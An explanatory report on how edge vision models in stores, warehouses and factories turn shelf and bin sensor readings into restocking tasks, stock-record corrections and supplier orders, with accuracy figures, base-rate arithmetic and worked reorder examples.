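# Edge machine-learning models that trigger restocking, ordering and machine movement in warehouses and stores

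## How a camera reading leads to a restocking order

Shops, warehouses and factories use cameras, scales and other sensors to monitor their stock, and many now pass the readings to edge models. These are machine-learning models that run on or near the sensor rather than in a distant data centre. If an edge model classifies a shelf position as empty, rightly or wrongly, a worker may walk to the backroom, a supplier may load another carton onto a lorry, or a machine may start to move.

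Automatic reordering is older than camera-based stock tracking. Retailers count stock by SKU (stock keeping unit), a distinct product in one size and variety. A small jar and a large jar of the same brand's smooth peanut butter are separate SKUs. For each SKU, the computer keeps a stock record, the number of units that should be on site. Oracle's *Grocery Store Inventory Management Explained* describes how deliveries raise this number and checkout scans lower it. When the number falls to a set level, called the reorder point, the software responds. Workday's *Concept*, a guide to one such program, lists three possible responses: a request to an outside supplier, a transfer from another site, or a notice telling a person which items need replenishing.

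The stock record in this arrangement is a running sum that nobody checks against the shelf. It becomes wrong when goods are stolen, broken or miscounted on delivery, because the checkout doesn't register these events. Jeff Gee co-founded Simbe Robotics, which makes a shelf-scanning robot named Tally. He explained in ASME's *What is that Robot Doing in My Supermarket?* that stores know when products arrive and when they sell, but have trouble tracking them in between. For example, a customer may pick up a bucket of fried chicken at the deli and leave it by the Oreos.

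A record inaccuracy is any difference between the stock record and the units physically there. Phantom inventory, the kind that keeps shelves empty, consists of units that are in the record but not there to buy. Suppose the record shows six jars and the reorder point is four, but the shelf is bare because someone stole the last six. The software places no order because six is above four. No customer can buy a jar, so no checkout scan lowers the record, and the shelf can stay bare for months. This is called inventory freezing.

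A camera provides a direct view of the shelf, which the inventory record lacks. But an image of the shelf front doesn't show the carton in the backroom or the second display by the entrance, so these systems generally compare the image with the record and use both to decide what to do.

### From one image to the next

The restocking loop begins with an image of a spot on a shelf, such as the place where a bottle of vitamins belongs. A fixed camera across the aisle may take one every hour. A robot takes one each time it passes, which at the US grocery chain Schnucks meant up to three times a day, according to RetailWire. The system can't detect a change on the shelf until the next image.

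A model then classifies the image. Focal Systems, a Californian maker of shelf cameras, says its models detect each hour which products are in stock, low or out, which are in the wrong place, which have been restocked, and which produce has spoiled. The company says its software first removes anything that could identify a customer or employee. The computing can happen in several places. In Vispera's shelf-monitoring product, Shelfsight, cameras send images to a computer on the premises while the cloud collects historical data, according to Intel. Simbe (2026) advertises faster processing on board the newest version of its robot.

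A picture of bare shelf doesn't show which SKU is missing, so the system has to identify it from the price tag below the gap or from the planogram, the plan of which product belongs where. Robotics & Automation News' *Schnucks grocery stores give Tally the robot some work to do* compares the planogram to a floor and shelf plan and adds that Tally also uses it to navigate. If the planogram or the tag is out of date, the model can detect a real gap and assign it to the wrong product. The model can also report a gap that does not exist (a false alarm) or fail to report a real one (a miss).

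Next comes the comparison with the stock record. The cases that Saldinger, in *Beyond Out of Stocks*, describes from his work as a partnerships director at Simbe fit into a small grid:

| Shelf in the image | Stock record | Likely explanations | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Units on hand | Stock in the backroom, above the shelf or in another display; or phantom inventory | Send someone to look, then restock or correct the record |
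| Empty | Zero | Sold out; or the item is on manufacturer hold or not orderable | Order if possible, otherwise leave the gap |
| Full | Zero | Staff filled the gap with a similar product; or the record is too low | Check the product, the tag and the record |
| Full | Units on hand | No visible problem | None |

The first row causes the most difficulty, as two of Saldinger's examples show. In one store, Tally found a vitamin missing from its shelf on 16 consecutive days while the record showed four units. Staff checked, learned that the last delivery was more than three months old, and set the record to zero, which triggered a new order. In the other example, paper plates were missing from the main shelf for seven days while the record showed 31 units. The data had the same pattern, but someone had put the plates in a promotional display elsewhere in the store, and staff moved them back. Setting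 that record to zero would have triggered an order for goods the store already had. Saldinger warns that this mistake disrupts the ordering logic and leaves a lasting imbalance in the stock.

A decision rule turns the comparison into an action. The rule has to filter the gaps, because a scan of a store with 50,000 products can find more than 1,000, and for many of them there is nothing to put on the shelf. Saldinger recommends using the case quantity, the number of units in one sealed carton. If the record shows at least a full case, there is probably an unopened carton in the building, which a new employee can fetch. If it shows less, the units are more likely to be on a neighbouring shelf or in a second display, and someone has to investigate. An item that has been missing for three days or more gets a separate alert. An older Simbe web page describes sending some gaps to store staff, some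 to the warehouse for the next shipment, some to suppliers who deliver straight to the store, and some to nobody because there was no inventory to restock.

A person or machine then restocks the shelf, and the next image shows the result. This can take an hour after a restocking task, but the shelf may stay empty for days after an order to a supplier. Every image taken during that time shows the same gap, so the rule has to count units already on order or it will order them again. Focal Systems also uses the later images to count restocks per employee so that managers can track productivity.

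### People sent, goods ordered, machines moved

A camera reading can send a person to do a task, order goods or move a machine, and the harm from a wrong reading differs greatly among the three. A person sent to a shelf by mistake usually loses a few minutes and can see that the reading was wrong. If the system orders goods by mistake, a supplier ships cartons that nobody needs, and fresh food may spoil before it sells. When a machine moves, there may be no time for anyone to check the reading, and an error can injure someone.

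Correcting the stock record falls somewhere between a task and an order. Entering a zero doesn't move any goods by itself, but in the vitamin case it triggered the order, so the employee who entered it in effect placed that order.

Finding gaps on shelves has so far proved easier to automate than filling them. In shops, the machine that moves is often the one carrying the sensors. The inventory robot Tally, for example, pauses for shoppers or steers around them, according to Robotics 24/7's *B&R Stores deploys Simbe’s autonomous inventory robot Tally across Nebraska locations* (2026). Machines that handle goods are mostly found in warehouses. Walmart has invested heavily in automating its logistics network, but ynet's *הרובוטים של וולמארט לא מצליחים להרים שק מזון לכלבים* (2026) describes robots there failing at simple jobs such as taking items out of boxes and handling heavy goods.

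### Fixed cameras at Walmart Canada

Supermarket News reported that Walmart Canada began testing Focal's cameras in 2020, added stores in 2021, and announced a chainwide rollout in September 2022 after a pilot in 70 stores. The retailer put the cameras in what it called popular areas. Retail Dive listed grocery, pets, health and beauty, frozen food and dairy, so the rollout covered every store but not necessarily every shelf.

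The trade magazine Vision Systems Design gives the fullest account of the equipment. The cameras run on batteries, connect by Wi-Fi and come in four types, for shelves, refrigerators, aisle ends, and peg hooks and produce. Every hour they scan barcodes and QR codes, which they can read from more than 20 feet away. According to Focal's website, a typical store of 30,000 square feet would use about 400 cameras, which installers can usually fit in a single night. These figures are not specific to Walmart. Focal trained its models on more than 1.4 billion labelled images from retailers around the world.

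Cameras also scan the backroom, and the software uses those scans to choose between a restocking task and an order. According to Focal Systems' *Automate Topstock & Backroom Scans*, one camera covers an eight-by-eight-foot bay. If a shelf camera detects a gap and the backroom scan has found the product, the software adds the item to a stocker's pick list, which puts the items losing the most sales first. If there is no stock in the back, the software orders more. At Walmart Canada, that order goes through the retailer's existing inventory system. According to Focal Systems' *Store Managers*, the scans update the inventory system hourly, which would mean that the camera readings also change the stock record.

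As described, every step from the image to the order is automatic, and people carry the goods. The backroom reading seems the most worrying step, because if a carton's label faces the wall, the software may order a product that is already in the building.

The evidence for the ordering step is weaker than the evidence for the cameras. Vision Systems Design quotes Robin DeMers, the retailer's director of store optimization, referring to "real-time, automated alerts for replenishment", which are messages to staff rather than orders. The claim that orders go out without a person involved comes from Focal's description of its own product.

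The British supermarket chain Asda tried the same cameras in five stores. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Asda kicks off trial of Focal Systems* quotes objections from Steve Dresser, who runs the retail consultancy Grocery Insight. He says that staff have to swap the batteries by hand, the images have low resolution, and the system is too easy to game by "facing over", which hides a gap behind other products. These are one observer's remarks, not test results, but Saldinger, who sells a competing product, also describes facing over in stores that discourage visible gaps. Employees fill the gap with a similar product, so the shelf looks full and the missing item can go without being restocked.

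### Tally, a robot that scans the aisles

Tally is about six feet tall and drives through the store while customers shop. It uses lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to detect people and obstacles. Other cameras and sensors near the top collect the inventory data. Gee told ASME that the robot moves slowly and only forwards, partly because children run up to it and sometimes want to hug it. Tally has no arms, and Gee said Simbe did not plan to add any for restocking shelves, because a machine for capturing data does not need them.

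The robot drives and scans automatically, and its images are automatically converted into a list of problems that goes to employees. At Wakefern, the cooperative behind the ShopRite supermarkets, an app on employees' handheld devices uses the data to show a prioritized worklist aisle by aisle, a vice president told Robotics 24/7. Employees fetch the goods and, in Saldinger's examples, decide whether to correct the record.

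Retailers connect shelf readings to ordering in different ways. In the vitamin case, an employee's correction restarted the store's existing ordering program. Schnucks integrated the shelf data into its automated replenishment system, according to RetailWire's account of a joint press release from the grocer and Simbe. Simbe offers this kind of integration to other customers too. Two chains with identical robots may therefore differ on whether a reading can lead to a purchase without anyone's approval.

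Tally has spread quickly. Its early trials involved two grocery chains and a sporting goods store. By October 2024 it was in stores of 29 retail brands, according to *Goldman Sachs-backed Simbe raises $50M in Series C funding* (Mathews, 2024). *Taking Stock of Physical AI* (A3, 2026), an interview published by an automation trade association in January, counts 55 retailers and more than 1,000 cities in 10 countries, though Simbe's chief executive would not give the number of robots. In October 2026, *AI inventory robot* (Song, 2026), relaying reporting by the Los Angeles Times, gave a total of more than 3,000 robots under contract worldwide. That figure comes from Simbe and may include robots that are not yet in use. The same article cites a social media post in which a store manager wrote that the supermarket group Kroger had deployed its 500th robot.

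*Robot on aisle 7* (Schlosser, 2026) reports that the Tally robot met with a mixture of wonder, anxiety about jobs and some fears about privacy when it appeared in a Seattle grocery store. In Los Angeles, where the Kroger chain Ralphs has introduced Tally, the grocery workers' union warned that the robot could cut staff hours and put benefits at risk.

### Factory bins that order their own refills

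The most complete automation is in factory parts bins. Factories use large numbers of screws, washers and other cheap items, which the trade calls C-parts, and running out of one can hold up an assembly line. Würth Industrie Service's *iBin®* describes a parts bin with a small camera module inside, which the German supplier introduced in January 2013. The camera photographs the full bin when it arrives, and the module treats that level as 100 percent. As workers remove parts, the module calculates the percentage that remains. RECA's *Our innovative visual ordering system* describes a version of the same bin, in which the module triggers an order when the stock reaches a preset lower limit. The order details go to the customer's business software with no manual step.

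Other bins weigh their contents. Würth Industrie Service's *iSCALE* presents a scale that connects to the bin as an addition to the company's automated range. Bossard's *Inventory and C-Parts Management* describes a sensor that wakes when the bin moves, updates the inventory after each use and starts replenishment at the reorder point. Weighing needs no machine learning, since dividing the weight of the contents by the weight of one screw gives the count. Even Würth's account of its camera mentions only measurement and calculation, so both kinds of bin are better evidence about automatic ordering than about edge models.

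These bins can use a simple system because each one holds a single SKU in a known place, and customers don't take items from it. There is also no second display or backroom to reconcile, so the sensor reading can serve as the stock record for that bin. When parts such as screws run low, the system orders more without anyone making a decision, though a worker still has to put the new parts in place. All the descriptions here come from companies that sell the bins, and they establish how the products are meant to work, but not how often they order wrongly.

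### How common these systems are in late 2026

Some large retailers have moved well beyond trials of shelf-scanning systems. The biggest camera installation with published figures is at Morrisons, a British supermarket chain. The Grocer's *Winner*, the write-up of an industry award, reports that more than 200,000 Focal cameras were fitted in 498 stores within eight months, and that the system alerts staff and reorders stock automatically "where necessary". A later feature in The Grocer, which reads like promotional material, gives a figure of 400 to 600 cameras per store.

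Focal Systems claims to have deployed more than 300,000 cameras. At 400 to 600 per store, that comes to roughly 500 to 750 fully equipped stores, most of them belonging to Morrisons. Simbe's 3,000 contracted robots would cover about 3,000 stores if each store had one. The United States alone has tens of thousands of supermarkets, so even with other vendors added, most stores probably still find gaps on their shelves by having someone walk the aisles.

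Even fewer stores must have systems that can place an order directly from a camera reading, since many installations only produce a task list. Morrisons and Schnucks appear to have gone further, according to an award citation and a press release. Factories have been able to buy self-ordering bins for more than a decade, but cost and the work of connecting them to existing software have limited their adoption. Many sites still rely on a person to notice when parts such as screws are running low.

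## Choosing the sensors and the on-site model

The choice of sensor affects which errors reach the stock record and the ordering software, because each type has its own blind spots. Sensors can't move a jar aside to look behind it, as an employee can. The main options are fixed cameras, roaming robots, weight sensors and radio tags, which are small labels that transmit an identity number to a nearby reader.

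| Sensor | What it measures | How often | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera | The front of one stretch of shelf | Hourly at Walmart Canada | Shoppers and trolleys in the way, glare, a knocked mount, a flat battery |
| Roaming robot | The front of most shelves, from close up | Once per round, up to three times a day at Schnucks | Gaps that open between rounds, blocked aisles, motion blur |
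| Weight sensor | The total weight in one bin or on one tray | After each change | The wrong product on the tray, or two products of equal weight |
| Radio tags | The identity of every tagged unit in range | Whenever a reader scans | Untagged goods, metal and liquids that block the signal, tags in range but on another shelf |

Cameras and robots take similar pictures, and the main practical difference is how old the pictures get. If shelf gaps open at a steady rate, a camera that takes a picture every hour captures each gap about 30 minutes after it appears, on average. A robot that makes three evenly spaced rounds a day takes about four hours. Simbe's system scans 5,400 items an hour, according to Robotics and Automation News, so one robot would need almost four hours to cover 20,000 items. But one robot replaces about 400 fixed cameras, and staff will notice a broken robot sooner than a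 single broken camera.

Anything between the camera and the shelf can cause a wrong reading. *Intel and Vispera ShelfSight*, a vendor white paper by Akgül, Yörük and Mohideen, lists shoppers, carts and floor staff as obstructions. *Robust Shelf Monitoring Using Supervised Learning for Improving On-Shelf Availability* (Higa and Iwamoto, 2019) describes how software from the Japanese company NEC handles them. The software compares each surveillance image with a stored background, discards moving regions, and then classifies the remaining changes as products taken or put back. A parked trolley could presumably still cause an error, because it doesn't move.

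A camera may also report a gap when customers have taken the front row but left stock at the back. *Enhanced Out-of-Stock Detection in Retail Shelf Images Based on Deep Learning* (Šikić, Kalafatić and colleagues, 2024) labels this case separately from a fully empty space. The distinction is useful because the right response is to pull the stock forward, not to order more. Training with both labels also improved detection of fully empty spaces by about one percentage point.

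The opposite case, a full front row with nothing behind it, is harder to detect. A camera facing the shelf can't detect the empty space, and a depth camera doesn't help because it measures the distance to the nearest surface. A weight sensor would register a light tray, but it can't identify the product on it. Radio tags can identify every unit, including those at the back, but someone has to pay for a tag on each one. *Designing an Efficient End-to-end Machine Learning Pipeline* (Jha, Mahjoubfar and Joshi, 2022), a study from the American retailer Target, describes such systems as expensive to integrate and maintain.

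A store can use different sensors in different areas. Fixed cameras make most sense where products sell out within hours, and a robot can cover aisles where products sell more slowly. Weight sensors and tags are easier to justify for expensive goods, particularly those in glass cabinets, where glare can ruin a photograph.

### Why the model runs on site, and what that costs

Jha and colleagues chose to analyse Target's shelf photographs on the ordinary servers already in its stores, which have limited capacity and many other jobs to run. They ruled out streaming the images continuously to a data centre because the files are large and store internet connections are often slow. Fitting thousands of stores with powerful graphics processors was also impractical.

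*Edge Deep Learning in Computer Vision and Medical Diagnostics*, a survey by Xu, Khan and colleagues (2025), adds that local processing shortens delays, keeps sensitive data off the public network and continues to work when the internet connection fails. A vehicle approaching a person can't wait for a distant server, but shelf monitoring can tolerate the delay. Šikić and colleagues consider one analysis a minute sufficient for shelves, and calculate that a single computer without a graphics processor could process images from 100 cameras in about 40 seconds. Bandwidth and privacy are therefore stronger arguments than speed for processing shelf images locally. However, local processing protects privacy only if the images stay in the building. ShelfSight's cloud service, for example, receives detailed shelf and product data.

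Models that run on site usually have to be smaller, with fewer parameters (the values a model learns in training), and this can reduce their accuracy. *What Matters for Grocery Product Retrieval with Open Source Vision Language Models* (Maminta and Atienza, 2026) tested 190 openly available vision-language models, which can match a picture to a written description, on 409 grocery products without any extra training. The best model, with 1.9 billion parameters, ranked the correct product first for 77.0% of images. The best model with fewer than 200 million parameters did so for 65.3%.

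Training data mattered as well as size. One design with 150 million parameters rose from 44.3% to 60.8% when its developers replaced unfiltered web data with a filtered collection. A buyer with a small on-site computer may therefore gain more from a better-trained small model than from a faster computer. Maminta and Atienza did not measure speed on real devices, so their results can only narrow the choice.

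Developers can also shrink a model by storing its parameters less precisely. They usually train with 32-bit numbers. Rounding these to 16 bits halves the memory they take up, and rounding to 8 bits halves it again, but the rounding can change the result in borderline cases. It also doesn't always make the model faster. When the Target team switched to 16 bits on a graphics processor, its largest model processed about 1.3 times as many images per second, while its smallest got slightly slower. On an Intel server processor, the switch made no clear difference to speed, but converting the smallest model to software made for that processor raised its speed from 3.9 to 67 images per second when it handled images in batches. A buyer should test the compressed model's accuracy and speed on the actual hardware.

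A chain with many stores will also end up running different versions of the model, because some sites have older computers that need a smaller one and some are offline when an update goes out. The same half-empty shelf may then count as a gap in one store and as stocked in another. When head office compares the two stores, any difference it sees may come from the software. Storing the model version with every reading lets head office check for this.

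### A planogram check, step by step

Yücel, Topaloğlu and Ünsalan (2024), in *Embedded Planogram Compliance Control System*, describe a complete system built from inexpensive parts. Yücel works for the Turkish supermarket chain Migros. The system checks shelves against the planogram twice a day, for example before opening, in these steps:

1. A battery-powered camera wakes on a timer, takes a small greyscale picture and compares it with the previous one. If too few pixels have changed, it goes back to sleep.
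2. If enough have changed, it takes a larger picture and sends it by Wi-Fi to a small computer elsewhere in the store.
3. The computer cuts the picture into strips, one per shelf. A network from the YOLO family, a popular group of fast object detectors, draws a box around everything that looks like a product.
4. The software identifies the products by comparing small visual details in each box, such as corners and edges, with reference pictures of the products in the planogram.
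5. It lists the products from left to right, with the number of each, and aligns this list with the planogram.
6. Where something seems to be missing, it searches that spot again with looser matching rules, and stops when the result no longer improves.

The alignment in step 5 uses a modified version of the Needleman-Wunsch algorithm, which biologists developed to compare protein sequences. Suppose the planogram lists three packets of tea, two of coffee and four of sugar, and the camera finds all the tea and sugar but no coffee. A comparison by position would report sugar where the coffee should be and nothing where the sugar should be. The algorithm instead inserts a blank opposite the coffee, so the sugar lines up correctly. Seven of the nine expected packets match, which gives a compliance score of 0.78.

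The researchers estimate that a store with 1,000 square metres of sales area needs about 100 cameras. A Raspberry Pi 4, a basic computer that cost $75 at the time, would take 2.4 hours to process the whole store using the smaller of their two networks. A $1,999 Nvidia board would take about 20 minutes. Ten Raspberry Pis could share the work for $750, and are probably the better purchase if the store only needs the results by opening time.

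They also calculated that a camera's battery would last about two years, but this depends heavily on the schedule. Taking and sending a picture draws an average of 243 milliamps for 12 seconds, and the battery holds 1,500 milliamp-hours. A camera that sent a picture every hour, day and night, would drain its battery in less than three months. In a store with 400 such cameras, someone would have to change about five batteries a day. A small solar cell under the shop's lights could extend the battery's life by one to two years on the researchers' schedule.

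To save power, the camera sends nothing when the shelf looks unchanged, so the computer cannot distinguish an unchanged shelf from a camera with a flat battery. A short daily signal from each camera would show that it is still working and would use little power. A time stamp on every reading would keep the ordering software from treating last week's picture as current.

To judge how well the system detects products, the researchers used precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the model reports. The F1 score combines them:

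F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is closer to the lower of precision and recall than their plain average is. A model with 90% precision and 50% recall has an F1 of 64%, while the average is 70%. The smaller network reached an F1 of 99.7% on 28 shelf pictures from Migros, but only 88.7% on a second collection with blurrier pictures and some shelves partly out of view. Until a store tests the system on its own shelves, the lower figure is probably the better estimate of how it will perform there.

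### How Target defined an empty shelf

The Target study is an early example of a retailer publishing its method in detail. In 2021 the team photographed shelves with an iPhone in stores around the United States and kept 1,000 images. All came from the paper towel and tissue aisles, where the rectangular packs leave gaps with clear edges. It used 800 to train the models, 100 to choose among them and 100 for the final test.

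Before training, the researchers had to define "empty", because even colleagues disagreed about it. They counted a space only if it was empty from front to back and top to bottom. It also had to be at least half as wide as the neighbouring product, which excluded the slivers between packs. A continuous gap counted once, however many products were missing from it. They drew a box around the front of each gap and did not label products, which saved a great deal of work.

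Under these rules, a shelf with one pack left at the back does not count as empty, so the model should not raise an alarm even though the product is about to run out. If two neighbouring SKUs sell out, the model should report one gap, so software that creates one restocking task per alarm would miss a product unless it also checked the price tags or the planogram.

The fastest model had a mean F1 of 68.5%, from an average precision of 63.8% and an average recall of 74.0%. It processed up to 67 images a second on the Intel server processor and 860 on a data-centre graphics processor. Larger models did little better, apparently because there were only 800 training images. The best mean F1 was 71.3%, and a network with about 80 times as many parameters as the fastest one scored 69.3%.

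The F1 of 68.5% is an average over ten levels of strictness, which required the model's box to overlap the hand-drawn one by between 50% and 95%. Overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box that found the right gap but overlapped by only 60% passed at the lenient levels and failed at the strict ones, although an employee restocking the shelf would find the gap either way. The score therefore doesn't mean that the model missed a third of the gaps, and it can't be compared with a vendor's claim of 98% or 99%.

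### Detection accuracy in 2025 and 2026

As of late 2026, models can find an empty space in a clear photograph fairly reliably. Identifying the exact product is still harder, and there is little published evidence on how well models do either task in stores they were not trained on.

Šikić and colleagues trained a gap-detection model on 511 photographs from four Croatian retailers and reported an average precision of 86.3% for fully empty spaces and 83.7% for empty front rows. Average precision summarises what share of a model's alarms are correct as its user lowers the alarm threshold to find more of the real gaps. When the team applied Target's approach to the same photographs, it scored only about four points lower. Most of the difference between 68.5% and 86.3% therefore seems to come from different pictures and scoring methods rather than better technology. A later system, *RetailDet*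 (2025), detects products and empty spaces together and reaches 85.2% precision with about 21 million parameters, which is small enough for many on-site computers.

Depth cameras also locate the gap in three dimensions, information a machine would need to fill it. In *ShelfChange3D*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a model that compares two pictures of a shelf taken at different times and draws a three-dimensional box around each product removed or added. They trained it mostly on computer-generated shelves, because staging and labelling real ones is expensive. On real shelves, it scored 46.7% on a lenient measure that required only 25% overlap between the predicted and actual boxes. After further training on 3,210 pairs of real pictures, it scored 92.9%. Training on the real pictures alone gave 21.0%.

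This is good evidence for combining simulated images with pictures from the actual site. It is weaker evidence about shops, because the real shelves were in a laboratory mini-market, the camera did not move, and the researchers removed products one at a time. When they required 50% overlap, the score dropped from 92.9% to 37.5%, and a correction step raised it only to 50.1%. This imprecision matters little for an alert to an employee, but a robot arm placing jars on a crowded shelf needs more exact positions. The researchers did demonstrate a two-armed robot restocking a shelf using these measurements.

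*Bridging the Catalog-to-Real Gap* (Zhang, Mazumder and Lomakin, 2026), a large product-recognition test from Walmart, matched cut-outs from shelf photographs with the studio pictures in the retailer's catalogue. Its model chose the correct product from 2,155 candidates 80.7% of the time, compared with 68.7% for a general commercial model from Google. The correct product was in its top five choices 94.7% of the time. Maminta and Atienza found a similar pattern, with 77.0% for the first choice and 94.5% for the top five. So the models usually narrow the search to a few similar-looking products, but sometimes pick the wrong flavour or size.

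That last mistake is serious for a stock system because it can change the record of the wrong SKU. The planogram or price tag can help choose among the five candidates, but using either one assumes that the product is in its proper place, so the system becomes worse at finding misplaced goods.

A large multimodal model can also make the final choice. *Zero-Shot Retail Product Classification*, a thesis by Martinez (2026), reports 85.7% accuracy with models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash. Such models normally run in a data centre, so using one gives up some of the benefits of local processing. A store could limit this loss by sending out only the cut-outs that its own model classifies with low confidence.

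Some published figures are much higher. The preprint *Real-time Retail Planogram Compliance Application Using Computer Vision and Virtual Shelves* reports 98.4% for products new to the model, after it received five sample images of each. Walmart's researchers aimed to do without new shelf photographs of each product, because labelling them costs too much when the catalogue changes daily. A small shop with a stable range might reasonably take five pictures of each product and get better results than Walmart's figure suggests.

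Performance in unfamiliar stores is the largest uncertainty. Šikić and colleagues divided their photographs at random, so pictures from the same store could appear in both the training and test sets. Walmart's team ran a stricter check by removing every test product from the training data, and accuracy barely changed, at 80.2%. That is encouraging for new products, but a new store also has different lighting, shelves and camera angles. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of how object detectors perform in new settings, warns that good scores on popular benchmarks do not show that a model will work elsewhere. A buyer should ask for results from a store that supplied no training images.

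In a 2026 student project at Carnegie Mellon University, general vision-language models inspected warehouse pallets for damage without special training. The models were useful for describing the damage, but the students judged them too unreliable to ensure safety on their own.

### What a 99% figure leaves out

Simbe advertises 98.7% accuracy in identifying SKUs and more than 99.3% recall for shelf conditions, according to Robotics and Automation News. Suppose a store has 20,000 shelf positions and 5% of them are empty. A system with 99.3% recall finds 993 of the 1,000 gaps. Recall gives no information about the other 19,000 positions, which have products on them. If the system wrongly reports 2% of those as empty, an assumption chosen for this example, it produces 380 false alarms:

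| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position is empty | 993 | 7 | 1,000 |
| Position has stock | 380 | 18,620 | 19,000 |
| Total | 1,373 | 18,627 | 20,000 |

Only 993 of the 1,373 alarms are correct, a precision of 72%. More than a quarter of the alarms would send someone to a shelf that needs nothing or report a false gap to the ordering software. This happens because the base rate, the share of positions that are really empty, is low. Stocked positions outnumber empty ones by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. After a thorough overnight restock, perhaps only 1% of positions are empty. The same system would then produce about 199 correct alarms and 396 false ones, and its precision would fall to 33%.

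Simbe separately claims precision above 99%. With 993 correct alarms, that allows about 10 false ones, or at most one for every 1,900 stocked positions. This may be achievable, especially if the robot's repeated passes help filter out mistakes. But the published claim omits the test set, the share of empty positions and who did the measuring, and a buyer needs all three to know whether the figure would hold elsewhere.

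An accuracy of 98.7% could also lead to ordering errors. If the same accuracy applied to gaps, the system would assign about 13 of the 1,000 gaps to the wrong SKU. Each wrong assignment could leave the missing product unordered and trigger an unnecessary order for another product.

Amazon researchers Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example of the base-rate problem in *Training-Free Object-Agnostic Jam Detection in Fulfillment Centers*. They tested ways to detect jams on warehouse conveyors, using 1,069 videos of which only eight showed a jam. One method was 88% accurate but found only three of the eight jams and raised about 123 false alarms, a precision of 2.4%. A program that never raised an alarm would have been 99.3% accurate on the same videos.

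The best method found seven of the eight jams with no false alarms. It missed a jam involving a very small piece of debris, but detected it when the researchers doubled the image resolution. They acknowledge that eight jams are too few for a reliable estimate, and that the share of jams in their collection doesn't reflect normal operations. Still, the test shows why overall accuracy is a poor basis for buying a system that looks for rare events. Precision and recall at the site's own base rate are far more informative, and they determine how many alarms people will have to check.

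### Why accuracy falls after installation

A model that passes its first test can still drift, meaning it loses accuracy after launch because products, lighting, layout or sensors have changed. Shops change often, and Jha and colleagues warn that models work well only on data that resemble their training data.

Products change most often. Zhang and colleagues describe daily additions to the range and frequent packaging redesigns. With their catalogue method, staff can add a studio picture of a new product without retraining the model. But a redesigned packet needs a new picture too, and some images in the Walmart catalogue are already missing or mislabelled. If nobody updates the picture, the model may match the new packet to a different product whose picture it resembles more closely.

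When a store puts up a seasonal display or rearranges an aisle, a planogram checker that still has last month's plan will report a correctly stocked shelf as wrong. New lamps, low winter sun and reflections from cabinet doors change the image even when the products haven't moved. A trolley can knock a camera out of position, and dust can build up on its lens. In Amazon's system, a moved or vibrating camera can make an empty stretch of conveyor look blocked, because the software relies on its reference points staying in the same place.

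Regular retraining can help. *From Offline to Periodic Adaptation for Pose-Based Shoplifting Detection* (2026) describes models that keep learning from unlabelled video in a store. They outperformed models that were not updated in 91.6% of evaluations, and each update took less than 30 minutes on hardware suited to on-site use. Shoplifting detection is a different task, but the result suggests that a store computer can do at least some retraining on site.

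If a product has been missing for weeks, a model that learns what is normal from recent unlabelled images may start to treat the bare shelf as normal and stop reporting it. Someone still has to compare the model's readings with the actual shelves from time to time, including shelves where the system has reported no problem.

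## Turning a detection into a task, a stock correction or an order

Once the model has detected an empty stretch of shelf and the software has matched it to a SKU, the software can change the stock record, order more from a supplier, or ask an employee to fill the shelf. These actions differ mainly in how long a mistake lasts and how likely anyone is to notice it.

A mistaken shelf-filling task wastes a few minutes but doesn't change the stock record. A mistaken order is more serious, because the unneeded cartons will arrive in the backroom unless someone can cancel the order before the lorry leaves.

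A mistaken change to the stock record is easy to miss, because nothing moves in the store when the record changes from 20 to 0. The ordering software then uses the wrong number in every ordering decision until somebody counts the product, so one bad correction can cause several bad orders. *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (Rekik, Oliva and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 stores of a British supermarket chain where full counts were about 150 days apart on average.

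### The reorder rule

*Inventory Inaccuracy in Retailing* (Rekik, Syntetos and Glock, 2019), a report for the retail industry group ECR, explains that many retailers use a reorder point to trigger orders. A common form of the rule also has a target level, and it counts goods that are on their way:

available stock = stock record + units on order

When the available stock falls to the reorder point or below it, the software orders enough to bring it back up to the target.

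Suppose a shop sells four bottles of a shampoo a day, with a reorder point of 8 and a target of 24. When the stock record falls to 8 with nothing on order, the software orders 16. If the delivery hasn't arrived by the next evening, the record shows 4, but the software adds the 16 on order to get 20, which is above 8, so it doesn't order again. The reorder point has to cover expected sales before a delivery arrives, plus a margin for busy days. A higher target means fewer deliveries but more stock to store, and more waste if the product is fresh.

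The reordering rule uses the stock record, not what is actually on the shelf. If the record is wrong, the software can apply the rule correctly and still order at the wrong time.

### Freezing

Suppose there is no shampoo left in the building, but the record still shows 12. That is above the reorder point of 8, so the system doesn't order more, and the record stays at 12 because there is none to sell. If this began just after a full count and the next one was 150 days away, the shop would miss about 600 sales.

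A smaller error would only delay the order. With five phantom units, the record doesn't fall to 8 until three bottles are left. Sales can't bring the record below the number of phantom units, so an item freezes only when that number is greater than the reorder point. Slow sellers are the most vulnerable because they usually have low reorder points, and three phantom units are enough to freeze an item with a reorder point of 2. A week without a sale also looks normal for these items.

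A shelf camera can end a freeze quickly. Once a person or the software sets the record to zero in response to the gap, the rule orders 24 bottles. But this correction works only because there are no bottles left anywhere in the building.

### The false zero

Now take a fresh soup with the same reorder point and target. It also sells four tubs a day, and it keeps for five days. The store has 20 tubs and the record is correct, but all of them are in the backroom fridge. The camera detects an empty shelf, the software sets the record to 0, and an order for 24 tubs arrives the same day. There are now 44 tubs on site. If they all have five days of life left, the shop sells 20 and throws away 24, as many as it ordered. (The target makes this slightly worse, since 24 tubs is six days' sales of a product that keeps for five.)

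The record also stays wrong. It is 20 too low after the false correction, and each later sale or delivery changes the record and the real stock by the same amount, so the difference remains:

| Event | Stock record | Tubs on site |
|---|---|---|
| Before the camera reading | 20 | 20 |
| The software sets the record to zero | 0 | 20 |
| 24 tubs arrive | 24 | 44 |
| The shop sells 16 tubs in four days | 8 | 28 |
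| The software orders 16 more, which arrive the same day | 24 | 44 |
| The shop sells 4 tubs on the fifth day | 20 | 40 |
| Staff throw away 24 expired tubs and scan them out | −4 | 16 |

On the fourth day the record reaches the reorder point, and the software orders more soup although 28 tubs are on site. After staff scan out the expired tubs, the record is below zero with 16 tubs still in date, and the software orders another 28 under its rule. The over-ordering can continue until someone counts the soup. If the soup came in tins, none would be wasted, but the store would carry 20 surplus tins the whole time.

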